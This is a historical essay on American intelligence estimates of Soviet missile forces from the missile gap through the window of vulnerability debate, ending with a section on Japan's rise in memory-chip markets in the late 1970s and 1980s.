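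The analysts then asked how many missiles the Soviet Union would want. About 50 launchers would be enough to hit each of the 25 largest American urban areas, and about 100 would give a moderate chance of severely damaging the bomber bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). With 300 to 500, Soviet planners could also attack less protected missile sites and other military targets. The analysts warned that these calculations used American standards for how much damage was enough and were not a firm basis for estimating Soviet goals. They still concluded that Soviet leaders would consider several hundred launchers a substantial force and were building towards one. Khrushchev had privately told officials from allied countries that 300 missiles could destroy the United States, which gave this conclusion some support.

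By 1960 the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force argued that missile launch sites could be in the rest. Its intelligence chief wrote in June 1961 that he had reasonably good evidence of deployment in six areas and that about 20 others were under consideration. He conceded that some might prove wrong, but wrote that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", and by that reasoning the estimate would not fall however many sites were ruled out.

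Unphotographed territory is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it is less likely to hide many launch sites than a few. If photographs cover half of the possible locations and a country places its sites at random, the chance of missing every site is one in four for two sites, but only about one in a thousand for ten. A country that knows which areas are being photographed can hide its sites more easily, and the agencies did not claim good coverage of half the likely territory until September 1961.

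Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied missiles, found a way to check for Soviet missile deployment without relying on photographs. He and his colleagues asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and calculated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. An effort that large should have left traces even in a secretive country. In August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief similarly objected that his colleagues' estimates were too high because they dismissed negative evidence as insufficient.

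### Possible missiles and probable missiles

In January 1960 Defence Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that earlier figures were based on what the Soviet Union could theoretically do, and the new ones on what it probably would do. The change was overdue, but it also lowered the forecast of Soviet missiles at the start of an election year. Gates denied that there was a gap, though his predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified a year earlier that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

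Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles before two committees on 29 January to explain why the administration had changed its "yardstick". Dulles replied that the yardstick was only part of the reason for the new estimate. The CIA had also seen more tests, and their steady pace gave it evidence about Soviet plans. The senators were understandably sceptical, given what they could see, but the new method was better than the old one. The estimate was still too high, because the agencies expected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year and there were four.

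Some officials thought the change had gone too far. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the head of intelligence at the State Department, argued that the estimate should also give the largest force the Soviet Union could have, which he put at 200 launchers. He called this less likely than a force half that size, but a president deciding how to protect his bombers needed to know about it. His objection was reasonable, as long as readers could tell the maximum from the more likely figure.

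By August 1960 the agencies could not agree even on what was probable. Their estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, used three "illustrative programs" to show how fast the Soviet Union might produce missiles and build launchers. Program A led to 400 launchers by mid-1963, program B to 700 and program C to 200. The agencies could work out what each total would require, but not which one the Soviet Union had chosen.

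Dulles picked program A, the Air Force picked B, and the Army and Navy picked C. Intelligence officials at the State Department, the Joint Staff and the defence secretary's office thought the truth lay between A and B. The document carried 36 dissenting footnotes. All three programs turned out to be at least twice the actual size.

The agencies disagreed much less about how many missiles the Soviet Union already had. Most thought it had deployed about ten ICBMs, and they acknowledged that they could not positively identify a launch site outside the test range. This helps explain the space historian Dwayne Day's claim, in *Of myths and missiles*, that CIA analysts argued for no more than a dozen Soviet missiles while the Air Force argued for hundreds. A dozen is close to the number the CIA thought already existed, but the CIA, like the Air Force, was forecasting hundreds.

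The agencies also estimated the threat each program would pose to American bombers. Under B, which used the Air Force's figures, Soviet missiles could severely damage most of SAC's bases by mid-1961. Under A, which used the CIA's, they could do so only a few months later, by late 1961. Under C, Soviet missiles would threaten cities in 1961 but not the bomber force.

According to Kaplan, few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Army and Navy seriously. Both services competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a low estimate of the Soviet missile force. The head of naval intelligence had also refused to believe in the first Soviet atomic bomb. These were fair reasons for suspicion, but the two services' estimates came closest to the actual size of the Soviet force. Their interest in a low estimate may partly explain why.

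### Who made the claim

The Air Force had the most obvious interest in a high estimate of the Soviet missile force, because it wanted money for a large force of its own. General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, declared publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's ability to retaliate. His intelligence officers went further than Air Force headquarters would, using charts and photographs in briefings to argue that Soviet missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. But the Air Force also consistently argued in its dissents that the Soviet Union would never settle for deterrence and was seeking clear military superiority, a view an officer could hold sincerely even if he also benefited from it.

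Symington, the former Air Force secretary, wanted to be president. After his meetings with Dulles in August 1958, he told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower was unmoved, partly because he had asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that it had rested on a string of false assumptions about production, including a second bomber factory that the Soviet Union never built.

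Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made a more careful argument. Albert Wohlstetter argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article of January 1959, that how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack mattered more than how many missiles each side had. He feared that too little would survive. The argument was sound, but RAND's conclusions still depended on the number of attacking missiles. Its analysts tested their conclusions against attacks with 150 or 250 missiles, which they thought was cautious. After 1958 they no longer received the national estimates, and they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

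The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop spread the alarm to a wide public. According to Military Wiki, he wrote in 1959 that classified intelligence projected as many as 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. His Soviet figure is more than twice even the Air Force's highest figure in the table.

John F. Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958, while he was running for re-election to the Senate. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him blaming the lost race on "complacent miscalculations, penny-pinching budget cutbacks" and rivalries within the government. The gap fit his larger claim that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower. In a television interview in October 1960, he said without qualification that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

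Dulles briefed Kennedy for over two hours on 23 July 1960, on Soviet missiles among other subjects. Day uses this briefing to correct the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he was president. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defence Department, so Kennedy heard only about the Soviet side. Dulles gave Johnson, Kennedy's running mate, a similar briefing five days later.

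The briefing does not show that Kennedy knew the gap was false. If Dulles used the current estimate, he would have given a figure of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, compared with the 65 Atlas missiles the United States had planned for that year. Kennedy could have found a gap using only the CIA's numbers. He can be criticized for presenting a disputed forecast as a certainty and for conflating the number of missiles with the danger of an attack.

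According to Licklider's *The Missile Gap Controversy* (1970), Eisenhower's officials generally accepted that the Soviet Union might have more ICBMs than the United States for a few years. They denied that there would be a "deterrence gap", because American forces were too numerous and varied for one attack to destroy. An unnamed official said more bluntly in Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* that the United States could already "destroy everything". Licklider thinks that whether there would have been a deterrence gap was the right question to argue about, but that it is almost impossible to settle because the missile gap that would have tested it never appeared.

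The evidence fits a coalition in which people of both parties accepted the forecast of a missile gap and Democrats used it to assign blame. The senators whom Parkinson and Potter name as supporters of the Air Force's case were Symington, Johnson, Kennedy and Henry Jackson, all Democrats attacking a Republican president. But McElroy, Eisenhower's own defence secretary, had told Congress about a possible three-to-one Soviet lead. High estimates also outlasted the 1960 election. Hilsman was working for Kennedy, who no longer had anything to gain from a gap, when he argued for a higher estimate of Soviet missiles than the CIA's.

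### Khrushchev's bluff

Khrushchev tried to strengthen the American belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts studied his statements that spring, and by June they had accepted this claim as fact.

The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library, used Soviet records to explain why Khrushchev lied. Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. In late 1959, after visiting America, Khrushchev decided that his country was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. He chose to cut conventional forces and rely on strategic missiles, but these would not be ready for several years, and he had to hide the weakness until then. The same records show Soviet leaders discussing how many floors to put on apartment blocks and what to do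 about collapsing balconies, which is hard to reconcile with a country that put missiles ahead of everything else.

Khrushchev may also have known how well the bluff was working. John Prados, another historian at the same event, said that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, a US Army officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff with access to the national estimates. Khrushchev could therefore have followed the American debate, but that does not prove he planned his boasts around it.

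Naftali is sympathetic to the presidents who had to respond to Khrushchev, who was threatening the Western position in Berlin and acting as if he had the advantage. Without good intelligence, it would have been dangerous as well as unpopular for a president to announce that Khrushchev was bluffing.

### Corona and the other new sources

Eisenhower approved a photographic satellite called Corona in February 1958. The first fully successful mission came in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. That one mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country, although the images were much less sharp. By then the U-2 flights had stopped, because a Soviet missile had shot down one of the planes in May.

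The first film contained no direct evidence about ICBMs. A second mission in December photographed a launch site at Plesetsk, in the north, and better pictures in June and July 1961 showed two launch complexes. Photographs showing no missiles at sites the Air Force had suspected were just as useful.

This checking had started before the satellites worked. In 1960 a group from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency (NSA) went through every suspected site. A participant recalls in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981) that they averaged about six sites a day. A first review in spring 1960 had already sorted about 95 locations, confirming only the test range at Tyuratam, listing four others as possible and finding the great majority doubtful or negative.

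Another clue came from a disaster at Tyuratam in October 1960, when a missile exploded during preparations for its first test. Moscow announced that the commander of the rocket forces had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area and a three-month halt in testing, and gradually worked out that the missile was a new type. It was smaller than the first Soviet ICBM and used fuel that could stay in its tanks, which gave Soviet leaders a good reason to build few of the older missiles.

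In April 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, first met with British and American officers. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed, though he warned that it would eventually be large. His word alone was not enough to overturn the estimates, but it agreed with the satellite photographs, which were not showing the expected missiles.

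The agencies still moved slowly. Their June 1961 estimate of 50 to 100 launchers rested on what they called their "sense of the tempo" of the program and a guess at how much they had missed. In early September, General Charles Cabell, then acting director of the CIA, told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (1961) that the estimate was probably too high. He wrote that Soviet leaders had apparently chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, even though they could have built many more.

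### What the September estimate got right

The agencies issued a new estimate on 21 September 1961, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now thought the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States and that the number would not rise much for some months. Even the low end was above the later count of four. The agencies explained that the low end allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers, and the high end for sites they had not found.

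Their forecast was better. They expected the force to grow once the new missile was ready, probably in the second half of 1962, and to reach 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The later count for that date is 91. They estimated how many complexes were under construction and how long each would take to finish, so most of the launchers they projected were already being built. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and about 250 for mid-1963.

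The agencies had also found a large force of medium-range missiles aimed at targets outside the United States. They estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, which could fly 700 or 1,100 nautical miles. Using photographs, they had firmly identified about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. Missiles in this belt could reach targets from Norway to Turkey, and missiles based elsewhere could reach the Middle East, Japan and Korea.

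The analysts had been right about medium-range missiles for some time. In August 1960 they had forecast 250 launchers by mid-1961, in the same document that was so wrong about ICBMs. They had watched the medium-range tests for years and knew much more about them, and the Soviet Union had built what it tested. But they had expected the force to stop growing at 250, and in September 1961 they acknowledged that Soviet planners wanted more missiles than they had supposed. They had also thought the missiles were in mobile units, when most were at fixed sites.

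Soviet missiles had seriously threatened America's European allies throughout the debate, but this threat got far less attention in Washington than the one to SAC's bases. The United States was vulnerable too, because the Soviet Union could still attack it with bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and even a few ICBMs could have destroyed cities.

### McNamara and Gilpatric

Kennedy's officials had accidentally begun to retreat from the missile gap months earlier. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, invited reporters to his office for a background briefing, and they reported that there was no gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated it as the new administration's first embarrassment. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, wrote to McNamara for details. The Republican National Committee's newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960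 campaign".

McNamara was right, but official intelligence had not yet reached the same conclusion. In June, four months later, the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, a range that included the 65 Atlas missiles the United States had planned for that year. The NSA participant thought Kennedy could have received an assessment that there was no gap around the time of his inauguration. The June figures make that doubtful, and the participant had not worked on that year's national estimate.

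The September estimate was secret, but four days later Alsop published its main finding, that the estimated maximum Soviet force had fallen from about 200 missiles to well under 50, too few for a surprise attack. The administration went public on 21 October, when Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told business leaders in Virginia that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. He was speaking during a crisis over Berlin, and his message was also for Khrushchev, who now knew that the Americans knew he had exaggerated Soviet missile strength. Gilpatric compared what each side could do in a war, as Eisenhower's officials had done when defending themselves against Kennedy's attacks. *Missile Gap*, an encyclopedia article, says public concern ended after that month.

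Kennedy later discussed the episode with McNamara in a taped conversation that the JFK Library has played in public. McNamara blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy joked that he had been one of the patriotic and misguided men who spread it, and suggested that Eisenhower's administration had helped. In 1963 he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a study of how the myth had come about.

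## What followed the missile gap, 1961–1983

Kennedy began to expand the American missile force while intelligence officials still forecast a gap. His first defence plan tripled the rate of building Polaris submarines, which carried 16 nuclear missiles each. It also doubled production capacity for the Minuteman, an ICBM that crews could fire quickly from an underground silo. When officials withdrew the forecast in September 1961, he did not reverse those decisions.

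### Why the United States built a thousand Minutemen

That month, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed a force for 1967 of 900 Minutemen in silos, 100 mobile ones and 656 Polaris missiles. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 mobile ones. McNamara calculated that the larger forces the Air Force and Navy wanted would cost about $10 billion more over five years and achieve little more. On his middle assumptions, either his force or the larger one could absorb a surprise attack in 1967 and still destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger force would do better against hardened missile silos but would still destroy only a quarter of them.

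His own figure of 1,000 also depended on Soviet missiles that did not exist. He thought the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers, but his target list for 1967 included 400 to 1,100 hardened ICBM sites, and he acknowledged there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening any. He also wrote that if the Soviet Union built more than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond, since it could add Minutemen in about 26 months. That was a good argument against the Air Force's request, but also for ordering fewer than 1,000 and waiting.

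In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor reported that most of the officials who had reviewed the plan thought it exceeded what they could justify on military grounds alone, particularly after the latest intelligence. They wondered whether so large a force would lead the Soviet Union to build more. They also expected opposition at home, because many Americans seemed to believe that security required ever more missiles, and the administration would have to persuade them to slow down.

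Two years later, budget director Kermit Gordon used McNamara's own figures in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* to show that the last few hundred missiles had little to do with deterrence. McNamara's test was whether American forces could absorb an attack and still kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Under the conditions expected in 1969, they could do so without any Minuteman missiles. Under pessimistic assumptions, they would almost meet the test with 950 Minutemen, and 250 more would raise the share of the population killed from 29 to 32 per cent.

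Gordon nonetheless proposed only to delay some of the missiles. He listed arguments against even that, including the difficulty of getting Congress and the public to accept a military budget with no further strategic build-up. He also noted that McNamara had already cut the Air Force's request and had the other service chiefs' agreement, which a further cut might upset.

Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press) explains the build-up through politics as well as strategy, and these memoranda support that approach. But McNamara refused well over half of what the Air Force wanted, so politics didn't simply override analysis. James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became defence secretary, preferred a cultural explanation. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he thought a "Pearl Harbor complex" had driven the United States to build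 bombers and ICBMs so quickly. That could explain why the fear of surprise attack outlasted the forecast of a Soviet lead, though it seems hard to test.

McNamara eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen, all in silos. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he said the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and that 400 of them would be enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He defended the margin by saying that security meant preparing for a "worst plausible case". The intelligence agencies had been moving away from worst-case forecasts since 1960, but the force planners who used those forecasts still added a worst case of their own.

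### Did American superiority lead to Cuba?

Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, a few months after Gilpatric had announced that the United States was far ahead. Many people have argued that the announcement led to the decision. The motive is plausible, because Khrushchev had hundreds of medium-range missiles but very few ICBMs, and medium-range missiles in Cuba could reach American cities. He wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power.

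But Khrushchev gave the defence of Cuba as his main reason. He had an interest in making a failed gamble sound protective, but the danger to Cuba was real, since the United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961. He also resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and he could have had all these motives at once. Kennedy secretly agreed to dismantle the Jupiters as part of the settlement, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

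The missile gap itself is harder to blame. The United States had no Minutemen in service when Khrushchev made his decision, and McNamara's plan for mid-1962 included 1,565 bombers but only 222 ICBMs and Polaris missiles. TIME's *The Soviets* puts the American advantage in nuclear weapons during the crisis at roughly ten to one. Much of that advantage came from bombers that predated the scare and from Khrushchev's choice to deploy only a few of his first ICBMs. But the scare added to the number of missiles on order, so he could expect his position to get worse, and after Gilpatric's speech he could no longer hide Soviet weakness.

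The claim that American superiority caused the later Soviet build-up has better support. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), a National Intelligence Estimate, says that Soviet leaders recognised in the early 1960s that they were conspicuously inferior and set out to correct it. According to TIME, the retreat from Cuba also humiliated them and contributed to Khrushchev's fall in 1964. His successors dropped his policy of cutting conventional forces to pay for missiles and expanded both, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*.

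The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes the idea that American weapons programs drove Soviet ones. Some of the chronology supports this objection. By October 1963 American analysts had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes, and construction of all of them had begun before December 1961, well before the Cuban crisis. For the 1970s, Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the arms industry. He concluded that the main cause of the Soviet programs was the momentum of the military industry and the lack of anyone able to restrain it. Soviet leaders chose three new missiles in the early 1970s largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and save money on converting silos.

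These accounts may describe different stages. A wish to catch up explains why the Soviet Union would want about a thousand ICBMs, but it is a weaker explanation for the roughly 1,500 it eventually built. It is still unclear how many it would have built if Kennedy had stopped at 600, a question Taylor's memorandum called difficult to analyse with any confidence.

### The opposite error

American forecasters underestimated the Soviet missile buildup. In October 1963 the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969, in an estimate later published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). They saw no sign that Soviet leaders wanted to match American numbers. McNamara said much the same in 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*. But the Soviet records that Podvig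 used show 1,254 launchers in 1970, excluding older types. By 1 October 1972 the American estimate of the Soviet force was 1,527 launchers, about 50 percent more than the 1,000 American Minutemen.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable, wrote a systematic study challenging the belief, then common among supporters of arms control, that American officials regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and built too many weapons in response. He published it in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 and expanded it in a 1976 essay that Zarate and Sokolski reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009).

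Wohlstetter went through the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-range prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972. He chose these statements because they were official, precise enough to be proved wrong and tied directly to budgets. Most predictions were ranges, so he compared the low, middle and high values of each with what the Soviet Union had deployed.

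Across 51 predictions, the low end was never above the real number, the middle was above it twice, and the high end reached it only nine times. For ICBMs, the high end reached the real number in two of 11 cases.

Some critics accepted that the forecasts had been too low but thought they had improved. Wohlstetter replied with a hypothetical forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 launchers, while the rival adds 100. In the first year, the forecaster predicts a total of 10 and the real total is 100. In the tenth year, 900 launchers are already in place, so the forecaster predicts 910 and the real total is 1,000. The forecast now looks 91 per cent accurate, up from 10 per cent, even though the forecaster still underestimates the year's additions by 90.

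Wohlstetter compared the predicted additions with the actual ones, leaving out silos that were already finished or under construction. On this measure, the midpoint of a typical ICBM forecast was about a third of the actual increase, and the forecasts got worse as the decade went on. The Air Force's forecasts followed the same pattern. They were still well above the other agencies' in 1962 but gradually came down, and by the autumn of 1967 the Air Force had accepted the common forecast, although the Soviet Union had added 380 silos in the previous year.

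The study has limits. It starts in 1962, just after the biggest overestimates, so it can't show that American forecasts were too low in general. The 51 predictions are also weaker evidence than 51 independent mistakes would be, because they overlap heavily and a single unexpected burst of Soviet construction could make several years of forecasts wrong at once. But according to the CIA's own history, the agencies did underestimate ICBM launchers in the 1960s. The error was about as many launchers as the earlier overestimate, but a much smaller share of the Soviet force.

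The most important objection is that Wohlstetter chose to count missiles and ignored their quality. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had been one of Wohlstetter's main opponents, makes it in Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). In the same years, officials had regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet progress with multiple warheads, and the United States was well ahead in total missile warheads. Gregory Jones, who had worked on the original study, replies that Wohlstetter never said the United States was spending too little and that he favoured equal reductions by both sides.

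Warnke's point about quality is strong. In 1974, the year the articles appeared, the intelligence agencies' high forecast was 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, while Soviet planners were aiming for fewer than half that number. Officials could therefore underestimate launchers while overestimating warheads. Wohlstetter disproved the claim that officials always exaggerated, but people who wanted to show that the CIA was soft on the Soviet Union could draw a broader conclusion from his figures.

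### Team B

Members of the president's board of outside intelligence advisers wanted a second opinion on the CIA's estimates. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts write competing assessments from the same data. The group became known as Team B. Its best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives.

That panel accused American analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders saw deterrence as Americans did. The accusation was partly fair, since Wohlstetter had found that many officials in the 1960s wrongly expected Soviet leaders to be satisfied with a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities. But the panel instead assumed, with little more evidence, that Soviet leaders were building a force to win a nuclear war. The official estimates soon moved in the same direction, and by early 1978 they described the Soviet goal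 as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

Team B also challenged the estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, which analysts measure by the radius within which half of the warheads land. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres, and an attacker fires two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 silos. If half of the warheads land within 400 metres of their targets, about 460 silos survive. If half land within 250 metres, only about 140 do. Underestimating the radius by 150 metres could therefore make an attack look much more effective than it would be.

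The table compares American estimates with the figures Podvig found in Soviet records.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the multiple-warhead missiles deployed from 1974 | 470 metres, changed to about 400 after Team B | 650 to 700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions deployed from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| Strength of Soviet silos, in pounds per square inch | 5,000, and in some estimates up to 25,000 | 1,500 at most |

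The CIA had already overestimated the accuracy of the first group of missiles before Team B intervened, and the revision that followed made the error larger. Podvig considers the revision itself small, but its effect grew after October 1977, when Soviet crews began testing the improved versions. American analysts mistook these for a new generation of missiles they had not expected until the 1980s, and assigned them the accuracy they had predicted for that generation.

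Podvig's figures come mostly from one official's papers, but they include results from flight tests. Those tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a missile fired at an American silo would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000, so accuracy at full range was probably worse.

### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s these estimates had become the basis for a new gap claim, that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. The United States planned to respond with a new missile, the MX, but not until the mid to late 1980s, which would leave a "window of vulnerability" until then.

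Those who made this argument, many of them connected with the Committee on the Present Danger, did not have to believe that Soviet leaders would attack. They reasoned that after losing its ICBMs, the United States would have no weapons accurate enough to hit the remaining Soviet silos. A president could still order an attack on Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have more than a thousand missiles left to destroy American cities. He might therefore give up, and because both sides could foresee this, Soviet leaders could press harder in any crisis.

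This claim, like Wohlstetter's 1959 argument, was about what would survive an attack, but it treated one part of the American force as the whole. The intelligence agencies themselves calculated in 1980 that American submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy without using ICBMs. Soviet leaders would also have had to risk their country on hundreds of missiles working together perfectly in an attack that nobody could rehearse, and then on an American president choosing not to respond.

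The estimates nevertheless remained high. In 1981 the agencies reported that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman missiles. Podvig calculates from the Soviet data that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991. He concludes that the window of vulnerability never existed, and that Soviet engineers put much more effort into helping their missiles survive an attack than into making them accurate. For instance, they developed missiles that could move by road and rail, and they never deployed the guided warheads they had been working on. He sees nothing in the documents that points to a plan for a first strike, though he does not think Soviet military programs were benign.

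In 1983 a commission appointed by President Reagan and led by Brent Scowcroft ended most of the argument. According to Podvig, it concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. Considering the American bombers, submarines and missiles together was enough to reach that conclusion, without better figures on Soviet accuracy. American intelligence did not sharply lower its accuracy estimate for one of the main Soviet missiles until 1985. The commission also recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had been the main reason for wanting a new missile.

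By then the claim had helped win support for the MX, for a more accurate submarine missile and eventually for Reagan's missile-defence program.

### Why the corrections overshot

The correction for the missile gap's overestimates lasted too long, partly because people kept citing the gap. In January 1964 McNamara warned Congress not to take long-range forecasts too seriously, and gave three examples from 1959 to 1961 in which the agencies had predicted far too many Soviet missiles. He then presented a new forecast for 1967, whose middle figure was 120 silos too low. Wohlstetter thought the earlier embarrassment had made overestimating more disreputable than simply being wrong. He also saw that the example was useful to McNamara, who was trying to hold off the services' requests for more weapons.

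Neither correction much changed how analysts made long-range forecasts. They were good at estimating what was already under construction, and Wohlstetter calculated that their figures for unfinished Soviet ICBM launchers were only about 3 per cent too low. A silo took about a year and a half to build, so they could forecast roughly that far ahead. Beyond that they had to rely on a view of what Soviet leaders wanted, which changed from a large force aimed at superiority, to a small one for deterrence, and then to one for winning a war. The failure of the previous forecast partly explains each change, and new evidence about Soviet plans explains much less.

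In the 1960s, forecasters kept expecting the Soviet build-up to level off while it was still growing. In his 1976 essay, Wohlstetter warned against swinging from understatement to the opposite extreme, but by the early 1980s forecasters expected the build-up to continue. In 1981 and 1982 they predicted about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, although Soviet planners had decided about a decade earlier to stop at 6,200 to 6,500.

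## Japan's rise in memory chips and the American alarm, 1976–1987

While American analysts argued about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, American companies were losing the market for computer memory to Japanese ones. This gap was much easier to measure because the industry counted its sales. According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 per cent in 1978 to 20 per cent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 per cent to 75 per cent. People disagreed mainly about why this had happened, whether it would continue and how much it mattered. Economists at President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, where Irwin was on the staff in 1986–87, doubted much of the chip makers' case.

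### How companies compete in memory chips

DRAM chips hold the data a computer is working on. They are standardised, so a buyer can replace one company's chips with another's, and the makers compete on price, reliability and speed to market. The first generation, introduced in 1970, stored 1,024 bits and was called the 1K chip. Each later generation stored four times as much as the last: 4K in 1973, 16K in 1976, 64K in 1979, 256K in 1982 and one megabit in 1985. Once a new chip costs no more per bit than the old one, sales of the old one can collapse within months. A company therefore has only a few years to recover the cost of its research and factory. By the mid-1980s a production line for one-megabit chips cost well over $100 million, according to the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

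Manufacturers make many chips at once on a thin wafer of silicon, and some don't work. The share that do is called the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so raising the yield from 30 to 60 per cent halves the cost of each working chip. Companies improve their yields largely by making chips and finding out what goes wrong, which economists call learning by doing. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, cites Irwin and Peter Klenow's study of seven DRAM generations, which found that the cost of making a chip fell by about 20 per cent every time cumulative output doubled.

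Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs $10 to make once a company has made a million of them. If each doubling of the company's total output cuts that cost by 20 percent, it falls to $8 at 2 million chips, $6.40 at 4 million, $5.12 at 8 million and about $4.10 at 16 million. If one company has made 16 million, its rival has made 4 million and the market price is $5, the leader earns about 90 cents on each chip and the rival loses $1.40. The rival would have to make over 4 million more chips at a loss before it broke even, and by then the price would probably have fallen again. In practice the leader's advantage is smaller, because some of the learning spreads to other companies, even across borders, as Irwin and Klenow found.

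Slumps matter so much because most costs are fixed. Once a factory exists, making another chip costs very little, so companies keep producing when demand is weak, and prices crash. Companies losing money are tempted to put off their next factory, but factories take time to build, so a company that builds during the slump has chips to sell when demand returns. If buyers are moving to a new generation of chips by then, it also starts learning how to make them before its rivals do.

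### How Japanese companies got ahead

American chipmakers lost ground to Japanese companies twice between 1977 and 1981. After the recession of 1974–75 they were cautious about building factories, and when demand surged in 1977 they couldn't meet it. Even IBM, which made chips for its own computers, had to buy DRAM from others. Japanese companies were ready with 16K chips and had 40 per cent of the 16K market by 1979. The Americans had just caught up when the next recession began in 1981. Japanese companies kept investing, switched to 64K chips and had 70 per cent of the 64K market by the end of 1981.

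Irwin thinks finance was perhaps the Japanese chip makers' most decisive advantage. Between 1978 and 1985 they spent about 28 per cent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16 per cent for American chip makers. Many American companies sold little except chips, while NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba also sold computers and consumer electronics. Large Japanese companies also often had ties to a bank that owned shares in them and would support them through a slump. Capital was cheaper in Japan in the early 1980s, and the strong dollar made American exports expensive. But the Defense Science Board doubted that a shortage of money was the main problem for American managers, at least in good years, since many chip makers had used their 1983 and 1984 profits to pay off long-term debt.

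Japanese chips were also more reliable. In 1981 a representative of Hewlett-Packard, an American computer maker, told an industry conference that the company had found far fewer defects in 16K chips from Japan than in American ones. American producers angrily denied it, but the industry later acknowledged the difference, and buyers moved long-term contracts to Japanese suppliers. Hewlett-Packard's finding is better evidence than either side's claims about itself, because the company bought from both.

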